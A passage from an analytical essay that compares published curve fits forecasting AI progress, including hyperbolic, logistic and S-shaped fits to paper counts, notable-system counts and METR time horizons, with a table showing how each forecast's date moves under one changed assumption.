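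Pedersen wrote the piece partly as a joke, but the method sensibly allows for a series that gives no date, which many forecasts do not. Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's attention to them accelerates. The data support the claim about attention better than the claim about machines, because the measures of machine progress could not have shown hyperbolic growth in capability even if it was happening. MMLU scores have a ceiling. The share of code written by Copilot had only two data points, and a hyperbola of this form can fit two points perfectly. Pedersen also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

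### Curves that level off

Counts of AI papers have also been used to predict a slowdown. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic curve to the total number of AI papers up to 2023 and found that growth would be fastest around 2024 and fade around 2035–2040. Pedersen had fitted a different curve to a different selection of papers and got a singularity in 2034.

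One study relies mainly on the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. It models this number as the sum of three logistic waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and predicts that the third will also fade around 2035–2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. It therefore concludes that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Their own comparison of curves gives little support to that conclusion. One alternative was the log-periodic power law, which has a critical date and which Johansen and Sornette had used for population and stock prices. On a standard criterion that penalises extra constants, where lower is better, the three waves scored 168.6 for all systems together and the log-periodic curve 168.9, a negligible difference. The waves did better on the separate series for academia, industry and collaborations between them, but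 the margin was wide only for academia.

The ceiling is uncertain as well. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to the three groups and another curve to the total, using practically the same data. For 2023, the separate curves add up to 767 systems and the curve for the total gives 772. But the separate curves level off at a combined total of about 1,255, while the curve for the total levels off at about 1,740, almost 40% higher. Adding the separate curves also puts the fastest growth in 2022 instead of 2024, and both dates are close to the end of the record.

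The forecast covers how many notable systems people build, not how capable they are, so models released since 2023 don't directly refute it. Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since April 2024, about when Jin and colleagues expected the third wave to start slowing. If their curve is right about the number of systems, that number is a poor guide to how fast capability improves.

The S-shaped curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons is easier to check, and its ceiling of about 200 minutes already looked too low when they published it. It fitted the data well partly because of how they measured the fit. They chose the curve to keep errors in minutes small, so the few latest models, which had the longest horizons, dominated the result. METR had chosen its curve to fit the logarithm of the horizon, which gives an error of a factor of two the same weight at one second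 as at one hour.

Ge and colleagues also tried a model that multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. Growth in basic abilities passes its midpoint in November 2024, and growth in reasoning in June 2026. This model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so nobody could have told the two apart when the paper came out in February.

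One can now start to test an implication of the second model. An S-shaped curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the product of the model's two curves can't rise more than fourfold after June 2026. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 89 days, as it has since 2024, it will have risen fourfold by the beginning of December 2026. If it doubles every 131 days, the rate since 2023, it will reach that point in late February 2027. However, METR's tasks may by now be too easy for this test.

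Ge and colleagues suggested that progress would continue only if another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrived. The highest score on Epoch AI's index has so far kept rising at about the pace of its trend since 2024, so either such a breakthrough has arrived or reasoning had more room to improve than their curve allowed. A gradual slowdown could still be under way without showing in a few months of scores.

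### How far one assumption moves each date

None of the forecasts above uses the 2014 model with delayed feedback, but its quadratic estimate is easy to apply to METR's horizons. The doubling time averaged 174 days between March 2023 and February 2025, and 113 days between February and November 2025. If it kept falling along a straight line through the midpoints of those two periods, it would reach zero in January 2028. That is about a year earlier than the singularity of the 10% curve, and the calculation doesn't require guessing how quickly doublings shrink. But as explained earlier, the acceleration may be no larger than its standard error, and lowering it by one standard error would leave no predicted date.

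The table shows the effect of one change to each forecast, to indicate what its date depends on. Some of the changes are more likely than others, so the table doesn't show which forecast is best.

| Forecast | Original date | Change | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's curve for the time horizon | infinite in December 2028 | doublings shrink by 5%, not 10% | September 2032 |
| Software quality after full automation | infinite after 16.65 months | returns ratio of 1.2, not 1.39 | 32 months |
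| Papers about emergence | infinite in 2034 | leave out the paper count | none |
| Quadratic estimate from METR's horizons | infinite in January 2028 | acceleration one standard error lower | practically none |
| Number of notable AI systems | fastest growth in 2024 | add up separate curves for the three groups | 2022 |
| S-shaped curve for the time horizon | fastest growth in June 2025 | separate curve for reasoning | June 2026 for reasoning |

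The singularity dates move by years or vanish because the time to the singularity is inversely proportional to the acceleration. Dates for finite milestones are more stable. If each doubling of software quality took 10% less time than the last, as in AI 2027, instead of 24% less, the singularity would come 45 months after full automation instead of 19. The ninth doubling would come after 28 months instead of 17, and after 40.5 months with no acceleration.
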